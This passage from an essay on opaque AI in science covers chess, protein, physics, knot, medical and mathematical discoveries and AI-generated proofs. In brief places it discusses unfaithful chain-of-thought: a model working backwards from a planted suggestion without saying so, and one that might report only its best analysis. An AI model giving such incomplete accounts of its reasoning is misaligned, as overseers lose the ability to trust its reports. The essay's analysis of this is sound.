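People often give wrong accounts of their own reasoning too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

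In another of their experiments, people memorised pairs of words, which for some of them included "ocean" and "moon". Later, when asked to name a laundry detergent, those people were about twice as likely as the others to say "Tide". The word pair was the human equivalent of a planted hint, but they explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it, without mentioning the pair.

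Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 looks similar. The physicist Janna Levin makes the same comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, saying she can't report how she constructs a sentence.

Ericsson and Simon, who defended the reports people make while thinking aloud, thought this conclusion went too far. The shoppers had to guess afterwards at a cause they may never have noticed. A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud. It can leave out influences and still be a fairly good record of the calculations that depended on it.

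### Whether science needs faithful reports

Scientists can judge a machine's argument without knowing how the machine reached it, just as they judge one another's arguments. The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so anyone with a calculator could reject the model's answer of 0.8 without knowing that the model had worked backwards from a suggestion.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes this practical view in Quanta Magazine, saying it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, agrees that people can use an opaque system whose results they can verify. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", because the reason affects whether people can trust the system on the next problem.

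She illustrates this with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. It had been watching people's faces for a sign to stop. The horse's correct answers could all be checked, but checking more of them wouldn't have revealed its method, so Pfungst had to change the conditions. More recently, an AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers even when researchers withheld the diagrams.

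Scientists already guard against influences that people don't notice or won't admit. In a blinded drug trial, doctors don't know which patients received the drug, so nobody has to ask whether that knowledge affected their judgement. A laboratory could similarly remove any mention of the result it hopes for from the files it gives an AI system, or run the same analysis with and without that mention and compare the results. Either method is more reliable than asking the model whether the mention influenced it.

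But a checkable argument can still mislead if it leaves out what else the researcher tried. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work in any one analysis. If a scientist runs 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one makes the drug appear to work is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A reader who sees only the one successful analysis out of 20 could check every line and find nothing wrong. Science therefore needs honest records of what people did, even if it doesn't need accurate accounts of what they thought. When an AI system runs its analyses as separate programs, a laboratory can record all of them automatically, even if the chain of thought leaves some out. If a model could instead compare all 20 in internal vectors and write down only the best one, the laboratory would have no such record of the other 19.

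## What people have learned from opaque scientific models

Some of the most successful AI systems in science write no chain of thought. AlphaZero outputs a chess move, and AlphaFold outputs the shape of a protein. To learn something general from such a system, scientists have to study its network or look for patterns in its results. Several teams have managed this, usually with a lot of human work.

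### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing human games, so it may have found ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

When AlphaZero plans, it compares possible sequences of moves, using its network to judge the positions. It follows one sequence and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in the network that set the chosen sequence apart. Suppose z is the list of numbers that describes the network's activity in a position. They searched for a list of weights, v, for which

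v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the sequence. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding up the products. Many lists could satisfy this, so the team favoured ones in which most of the weights were zero. Each v picked out something that was more strongly present in the moves AlphaZero chose than in those it rejected. The team called this a concept, although at that stage nobody knew what it meant in chess.

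Most of these concepts were not useful for teaching. To test a concept, the team picked positions in which it was strongly present and trained a second network to copy AlphaZero's moves there. The team dropped the concept if the second network didn't then play more like AlphaZero in new positions of the same kind. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that this test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

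The team also wanted ideas that were missing from human chess. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in the same number of human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games rebuilt it better. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first test. Out of every 1,000 concepts, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both. Kim (2023), a member of the team, says in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that Lisa Schut then checked the remaining concepts by hand to make sure they weren't silly, which she could do because she had been a professional chess player.

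### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions and chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the new positions.

In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points and the other two as six together, so they would normally make this exchange only for an immediate gain, such as checkmate. AlphaZero did it to weaken the opponent's position and gain long-term control of the board. Kim said grandmasters who studied this concept improved by 50 percent. There were some concepts, though, that none of them learned.

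Four players is a very small sample. If studying AlphaZero's moves had no effect, and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group in their main text, so the improvement might partly come from practice or from easier positions in the final round. But Kim pointed out that coaches can spend months teaching players at this level one new thing. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

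The grandmasters saw only moves, with no explanation in words, and had to work out for themselves what the moves had in common. Polanyi thought scientists pass on tacit knowledge in this way, though here AlphaZero took the mentor's place. A player could improve her judgement without being able to say what she had learned.

### AlphaFold and the folding it leaves out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind trained it on shapes that experimenters had worked out over several decades. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from different species, because two amino acids that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded protein.

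Biologists knew about that clue before AlphaFold, but nobody can explain in detail how the network combines it with everything else it has learned. AlphaFold also predicts only the finished shape, with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is. It doesn't describe the order in which the chain folds or the forces that drive the folding.

Opaque scientific models have given people an enormous number of answers. DeepMind has released more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, and a biologist who cares about one protein can look it up and test the prediction. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaFold with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, and AlphaZero, whose discoveries gave people new intuitions. It calls AlphaFold's discovery "unlearnable", which is too strong because nobody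 has shown that people couldn't learn it. But an expert with access to AlphaFold still can't do in her head what the network does.

Researchers have begun to look inside similar models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an openly available model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the first network's activity into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then proposes a biological meaning for a feature and derives a prediction that could prove the proposal wrong. Most features never get a clear meaning, so the method is also designed to predict which ones are worth testing. This cuts the number of tests for each interpretable feature to less than a quarter, but finds only slightly more than half of the interpretable features. The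 work is useful progress on labelling the parts of a model, but it is still far from explaining how proteins fold.

### Newton's law from a network

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extracted a complete formula from a network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They gave the network the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals over 30 years, and it learned to predict how each body would accelerate.

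The team designed the system so that its parts had physical meanings. One part, the only opaque one, took the distance and direction between two bodies and produced the force on one of them. The system applied an equal and opposite force to the other body, added up the forces on each body, and divided each total by a number that it adjusted during training. Because acceleration is force divided by mass, this number served as the body's mass.

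The team then used symbolic regression to find a formula that gave the same forces as the network. The program tried more than a hundred million formulas, favouring those that gained a lot of accuracy for a little extra complexity. The best was Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G × M₁ × M₂ / r²

where M₁ and M₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. The network's predicted orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months, while the formula's stayed closer. When the team replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9.1 to 1.6 percent.

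But Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law of gravity only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that no direction in space is special. With less guidance, the other planetary network produced forces that differed from Newton's.

The data also made the task easier. The positions came from tables that NASA calculates from equations of motion and adjusts to fit astronomers' observations. Those equations already contain Newton's law, with small corrections from Einstein's theory. The program may therefore have recovered the formula used to calculate the positions, as it would have with Ptolemy's table of refraction, although in this case the formula was correct.

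### The part of the molecule that matters

The chemists who found synthecin couldn't say why their network preferred its building blocks. In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues tried to explain the predictions of a similar network. According to *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, a review article, they trained it on laboratory results for 39,312 compounds, then used it to predict the antibiotic activity and human-cell toxicity of 12,076,365 others.

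Wong's team searched promising molecules for small pieces that the network would still rate highly on their own. Suppose a molecule of 40 atoms scores 0.9. A program removes a few atoms at a time and finds that a 12-atom piece still scores 0.8. The network is probably responding to that piece, and a chemist can draw it and look for other molecules that contain it. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the ones that stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* were concentrated in groups that shared one of these pieces. Compounds from one group also reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

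*The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, another review, uses this study as its example of "explainable" deep learning, which it defines as methods that let people understand the processes underlying an algorithm. The study only partly fits that definition. The pieces showed chemists what the network was responding to, but not how it had learned to associate them with killing bacteria, or how the compounds kill. Separate laboratory experiments suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient that bacteria maintain across their membranes. Still, chemists can use a drawing of an active piece to design new drugs, which they couldn't do with only a score.

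### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is moved or stretched. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural non-Euclidean shape with a definite volume.

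Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected that the algebraic and geometric invariants of knots were connected. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), they trained a network to predict a knot's signature, which is an algebraic invariant, from a long list of geometric measurements. The network succeeded, so there was a connection, but its predictions didn't show what the connection was.

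They then calculated how much the prediction changed when each measurement changed slightly. Three measurements stood out. They describe two complex numbers, λ and μ, which give the lengths and directions of two curves on a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. A second network that received only these three did almost as well as the first. With so few quantities to think about, the mathematicians found a simple combination, which they named the natural slope:

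slope = real part of λ/μ

If λ is 20 and μ is 1 + 2i, then λ/μ is 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. The slope tends to be about twice the signature, so such a knot would probably have a signature near 2.

The team first conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature could never be much larger than the volume. Several large collections of knots agreed with this, but the mathematicians then constructed knots for which it was false. They returned to the network's list of influential measurements, took another one, the injectivity radius (roughly, how narrow the space gets), and proved that for some constant c

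|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for every knot with this kind of geometry.

The network's part of the work took a few hours on one graphics processor. People chose what to compare, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The function the network learned is still unknown, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

That independence matters because methods for finding influential inputs are unreliable. In 2018 Kim and other researchers replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, and some of these methods produced explanations that looked almost the same as before. Kim also said that an input can get a score of zero and still affect the prediction. She thought such methods could still be useful for suggesting hypotheses when little is at stake, which is how Davies and colleagues used theirs. It would be much riskier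 to use one to decide who can join a medical trial, as Kim said one published study had done.

The same project also produced a result on the mathematics of symmetry. The inputs that most influenced a network formed a strange pattern, which led the team to a formula that would settle a 40-year-old conjecture. They checked the formula in about three million cases but didn't prove it in general.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

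Biology has no proofs, and its models are larger. The most promising recent case is Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, and Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, examined how Pleiades did this and found that the model relied mainly on the lengths of the fragments. The researchers then used this pattern to build a much simpler classifier that people could understand. They report that, in a separate group of people, it held up better than previously published kinds of biological marker.

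People learned which measurement to make, and they no longer need Pleiades to make it. They still don't know why the lengths differ in people with Alzheimer's. The trade publication GEN notes that fragmentation reflects how cells pack their DNA and how they die, so biologists have some idea where to look for the cause. The separate group makes it less likely that the result comes from something irrelevant, such as how one clinic stored its blood samples, but the evidence comes from the company that did the work. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model with many possible uses). Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, so the new part was the connection to Alzheimer's.

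Researchers have learned less from other biological models. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. He found more than 107,000 features, many of them matching known groups of genes or proteins that work together, but the models mostly hadn't learned which genes control which others. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports that only 6.2 percent of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, produced a response specific to the genes they control. When Kendiukhov used data from several tissues, this rose only to 5 out of 48, or 10.4 percent.

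This is a failure of the models more than of the tools for reading them. Genes may be active together because of a common cause, without controlling each other, and a model can predict activity well from such associations alone. But *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* extracted a compact algorithm from scGPT for analysing how blood cells develop. It claims this is the first algorithm extracted from a foundation model in this way that can compete with existing ones.

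*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes from this mixed record that interpretability research explains the model, not the world. The planetary network had learned the wrong forces, so even a perfect explanation of it would describe the wrong physics. Each successful team eventually had to test its findings outside the model, with a proof, a laboratory experiment or a new group of patients.

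### How the successes were chosen

These cases can't show how often people can learn from an opaque model, because most of the methods find only what people are likely to understand. The search for formulas favours short ones, so it would fail on a process that has no short formula, which may be true of protein folding. Wong's team looked for small pieces of molecules, so they could not have explained why a drug works if the cause was its whole shape. Davies and colleagues say their approach needs large sets of examples that people can calculate, and a pattern that shows up in them.

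The chess study made this selection openly, by discarding any concept it couldn't teach. Many of the 97.6 percent it discarded may have been meaningless, since a search for patterns in thousands of numbers will always find some that fit by accident. Others may have been real but too complicated for the student network to learn from a few examples. The test doesn't distinguish between them, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond teaching. The student was also a network, which might well learn something that a person can't, or the reverse.

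Publication adds to the problem because failures tend to go unrecorded, as they do in histories of science. Kendiukhov's paper shows that partial failures do get published, though. AlphaFold has probably changed scientific practice more than any other case here, but it is also the case where people have learned least about how the model reaches its answers.

### Concepts further from human ones

The grandmasters were learning small additions to a game they had studied all their lives. They already knew what a queen was worth and why a player might sacrifice one. Kim compared the general difficulty of teaching a new concept to that of explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for an attachment that is less than love and grows only with time. Someone can learn what it means, but may first need to learn a lot about Korean culture. A concept that depends on ten others nobody understands yet would take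 much longer to teach than a queen sacrifice, and the teacher would have to know which of the ten to teach first.

Some evidence suggests that networks move away from human concepts as their play gets stronger. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tried to detect six human ideas in its activity, such as control of the centre. Their accuracy reached 85 percent in the early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 percent in the deep layers, which are closer to the choice of move. They conclude that the network's thinking becomes increasingly alien. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers only have to produce a move, so the network may use an idea like control of the centre in earlier layers and then drop it.

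A model that can talk might teach better than AlphaZero, which could only show its moves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models explain their concepts in conversation, give examples and quiz the student to find misunderstandings. The student then has to predict how the model would classify new examples. This test is a sensible precaution because a model's explanation may not be faithful, and a student who has learned a false one will tend to predict badly.

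Even good teaching may not let people learn everything machines know. Kim thinks that people will have time to learn only part of it, and that they may be unable to understand some of it at all. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* draws a more hopeful comparison with human culture, in which people select good strategies and pass them on in combination. A population can therefore maintain strategies too complex for any individual to have found.

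Chess also made it unusually easy to know what to teach. Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because it had beaten the best other programs. In a field without such a test, a scientist who learned to predict a network's judgements perfectly might have learned only its mistakes.

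## What general AI models have discovered, and how readable it was

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can produce a written argument for its answer. In 2025 and 2026, language models proved theorems and proposed drugs, and people could often check the arguments or test the proposals. Afterwards, specialists understood some results much better than others, even among results from the same company.

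| Result | How the search worked | What people can read | Who checked it | Do specialists say they understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus tails, 2025 | Language models in named roles | Written hypotheses | A laboratory that already had the answer | Yes |
| Drug for an eye disease, 2025 | Language models in named roles | Written hypotheses and analyses | Tests on cells | Partly |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | One attempt by one model | Proof, edited chain of thought | Outside mathematicians, later Lean | Yes |
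| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 10,000 agents | 166-page paper, Lean code | Lean, with people still reading the paper | Very little so far |
| Yang–Mills, October 2026 | OpenAI has said little | About a million lines of Lean | Lean and five physicists | Not fully |

### A counterexample found in one attempt

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n, but a grid gives more if you shrink it so that a longer distance becomes the unit. For example, nearly every point in a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n pairs, since each pair is shared by two points. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying it by another prime, 17, gives 1,105, a distance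 of √1105 at which nearly every point has 32 others.

Erdős used more and more of these primes as the grid grew and got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same must happen for every arrangement. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

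*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea and gives a shorter proof. A grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and added primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which each number takes more whole numbers to describe.

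In Erdős's system, the prime 101 splits into one pair of factors, (10 + i)(10 − i). In the larger systems it splits, roughly speaking, into f pairs, and f can be as large as you like. Each way of combining these factors gives a direction in which one point can lie a unit from another. If there are k + 1 options for each pair, the number of directions is at least

((k + 1) / r²)^f

where r is 510,510 and people can choose k. The number of points also grows like some fixed number A raised to the power f. If each point has on average B^f partners, after allowing for points near the edge, then

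B^f = n^(log B / log A)

This is a fixed power of n, so the conjecture fails if B is greater than 1. The short proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Will Sawin, one of its authors, later raised to 0.014.

The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one that OpenAI had built for mathematics, and no other software guided it through possible strategies. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training, though Quanta Magazine notes that developers typically train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with help from Codex, another OpenAI system.

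OpenAI released a summary of the model's chain of thought that two experts had rewritten using Codex, although Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought itself. Arul Shankar, a co-author of the *Remarks*, reports that most of the model's thoughts were about finding a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, then worked methodically. At one point it suggested that the enormous size of some number systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

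This record is fuller than the one Poincaré left of his idea on the bus, but it has gaps. For example, the model used a slightly more awkward family of number systems than it needed, and the only clue to its reason is a line about possible "nuisances" in the simpler family.

Outside specialists had no trouble with the proof itself. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check it, says he soon convinced himself that it was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes two earlier theorems, and the team checked its statements of them by hand against the original sources.

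### How much of a hint people would have needed

Sawin explains that mathematicians probably missed the construction because replacing Erdős's number system with any larger fixed one gives exactly his old result. The result improves only if the system keeps growing. A supervisor who rewarded visible progress at each step would have seen none and might have stopped the work.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He considered letting the size grow but found this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can pursue such difficult approaches for longer without becoming overwhelmed.

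Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, thinks a person would have had to meet four unlikely conditions to find the counterexample: spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. If each condition held for one mathematician in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for one in 10,000. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a team with the right expertise could have found the counterexample if told to look for one. Without the AI's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble that team.

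Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because the expert could instead try all 2^k possible sets of hints. Ten bits would mean 1,024 sets. For the unit-distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to Gowers. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than for the proof that Larry Guth and Nets Katz found for a related problem about distances.

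Gowers at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. A proof seemed to require a major new idea, so he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bubeck also says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools where nobody had applied them successfully before. Gowers would still have recommended the paper to one of the best journals in mathematics.

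Bloom answered "a moderated yes" when asked whether the proof had taught people anything about the problem. The proof showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than people suspected, but it didn't introduce the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. People have already used what they learned. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how many different results you must get by adding or multiplying the numbers in a set.

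### The problems that stayed open

OpenAI's model solved the unit-distance problem during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. As Wood points out, the published proof doesn't show how often AI systems claim proofs that are wrong. Two studies of Bloom's list give some idea of how often attempts fail. A team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures marked as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. A later DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 open problems, or about 2.5 percent.

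Amateurs have also solved Erdős problems with language models anyone can use. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had used one to solve Problem 333. A few hours later, somebody pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Within two weeks, Barreto and Price had solved another problem, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and publishes mathematics in his free time, says the ideas in many of his recent papers came from AI. He studies each proof until he can write a simpler and more general one. Bloom says other people post AI-written and AI-checked papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody will ever read.

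*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a more organised search. The system divides research into stages and keeps a shared record of partial results, objections and failed attempts, which it uses to choose its next strategy. After OpenAI's announcement, the developers tried the system on the unit-distance problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds it produced a 22-page draft based on the same central idea. If the draft is sound, a process with readable stages can also reach this idea. But the developers already knew the problem was worth attempting, and Bloom and Wood say this was much of what people had lacked.

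### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a place where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

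For a fluid of density 1, anyone can choose a motion and calculate the force it requires:

force = acceleration + pressure gradient − viscous friction

If the motion reaches infinite speed, the force usually becomes infinite too. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. The terms that add up to the force grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

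OpenAI ran many copies of a newer model than the one that produced the unit-distance proof. The copies worked as agents in groups, and could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that singularities are impossible, and others that they can occur. After about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without friction, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

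The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof appeared 88 hours after the first agents started. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, estimated that organising the model as many cooperating agents accounted for less than 10 percent of the success, but OpenAI had not run the expensive comparisons that would test this.

The agents wrote about 130 billion word fragments while solving the problem. If a fragment is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 700 years to read them all. So nobody could follow the whole search, even if the agents wrote down every useful thought.

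The finished paper is also hard to follow. Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "so far it's been very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his research, said that "the paper is not written for humans".

Specialists had trouble identifying even the main idea of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the proof relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity from infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. By mid-October, several groups of experts thought it probably used a different approach, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*,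 a Chinese summary of reporting by Scientific American. One of the mathematicians, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, said the resemblance to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method might be superficial and that OpenAI may have published the proof before understanding it.

GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, had translated the result into Lean in 17 hours, and the translation passed Lean's check. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the check supports the theorem but not the paper's proof, which people have spent weeks trying to understand.

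The result satisfies one of the official statements of the prize problem, though OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The result doesn't settle whether a singularity can form without an outside force, a question many mathematicians care about more.

The credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models to solve a related problem, and rumours of their work led OpenAI to start its own. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from what he had typed into its products. OpenAI at first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the two researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models. After an investigation, it said Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the result.

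The first proof a language model gave Buckmaster and Alpöge was also hard to read, and Buckmaster called it "the most horrendous I have ever read". They had planned to write it up more elegantly, but published early when they learned that OpenAI knew of their progress. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, calling it "AI slop".

### More proofs than readers

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from its unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that anyone who had found one of the results, on the Riemann hypothesis, would instantly have won a Fields Medal. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need about 28 years to study them all. More than two dozen Fields medallists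 had by then signed an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

Later that month, OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and a full solution must prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory is sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof and asked five outside physicists to assess it.

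On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, after its members had checked that the theorem in about a million lines of Lean code was the right one, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which outsiders could not read as of that report. The committee has published the Lean code, so other mathematicians can examine it, but code of that length is a poor way to learn why the theorem is true.

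The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the result a very important milestone. But he thinks Balaban's programme was very complex rather than fundamentally blocked, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the second part of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

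### Named roles in the laboratory

Ought wanted people to build AI systems from parts with clear jobs, and some systems for experimental science look like this from the outside. Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, gives copies of a language model separate roles, such as proposing hypotheses, criticising them and improving the best ones. Copies also argue over pairs of hypotheses, and the system uses the results to rank the hypotheses, much as chess players are ranked. The copies do all this in ordinary language, so a scientist can read why one proposal beat another, although the models themselves are still opaque.

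In its best-known test, the co-scientist had to explain how certain packets of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already found the answer in the laboratory but hadn't published it. The packets acquire tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. New Scientist later reported that the team's 2023 paper, which described how the packets take virus tails, was among the material they gave the system. The step left for the co-scientist was useful but much smaller than the early publicity suggested.

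In May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, described Robin, a system it used to look for drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One part of Robin searched the literature and suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris. Robin then proposed drugs, people tested them on cells, and another part of Robin analysed the data and suggested the next experiment. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. A biologist can follow the argument for the drug from one stage to the next. The tests confirmed that ripasudil helps cells in a dish clear debris, but they don't show whether it helps patients.

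In both cases, laboratory work supported a proposal that used familiar concepts. It is harder to tell how much the AI contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the enzymes for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The enzymes can be real whoever deserves the credit, but if Claude started from the group's findings, the discovery is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. A complete record of what the model read would help to settle how much it contributed, even if nobody could explain its internal computation.

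Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, in these cases the agents could do work that can be checked by running code, but fell short where experts had to judge the research as a whole.

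### Outcome training with written arguments

OpenAI probably trained the model that wrote the unit-distance proof largely on outcomes, yet specialists could check the argument, simplify it to a few pages and use it in new work. The proof therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute.

Bubeck says that the model reasons as a person would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks such models do something closer to "approximate retrieval" from their training text, and that the intermediate words mainly help with that retrieval. In 2025 his laboratory replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. It is therefore doubtful that the chain of thought shows how the model made the discovery, but the proof still contains its own reasons.

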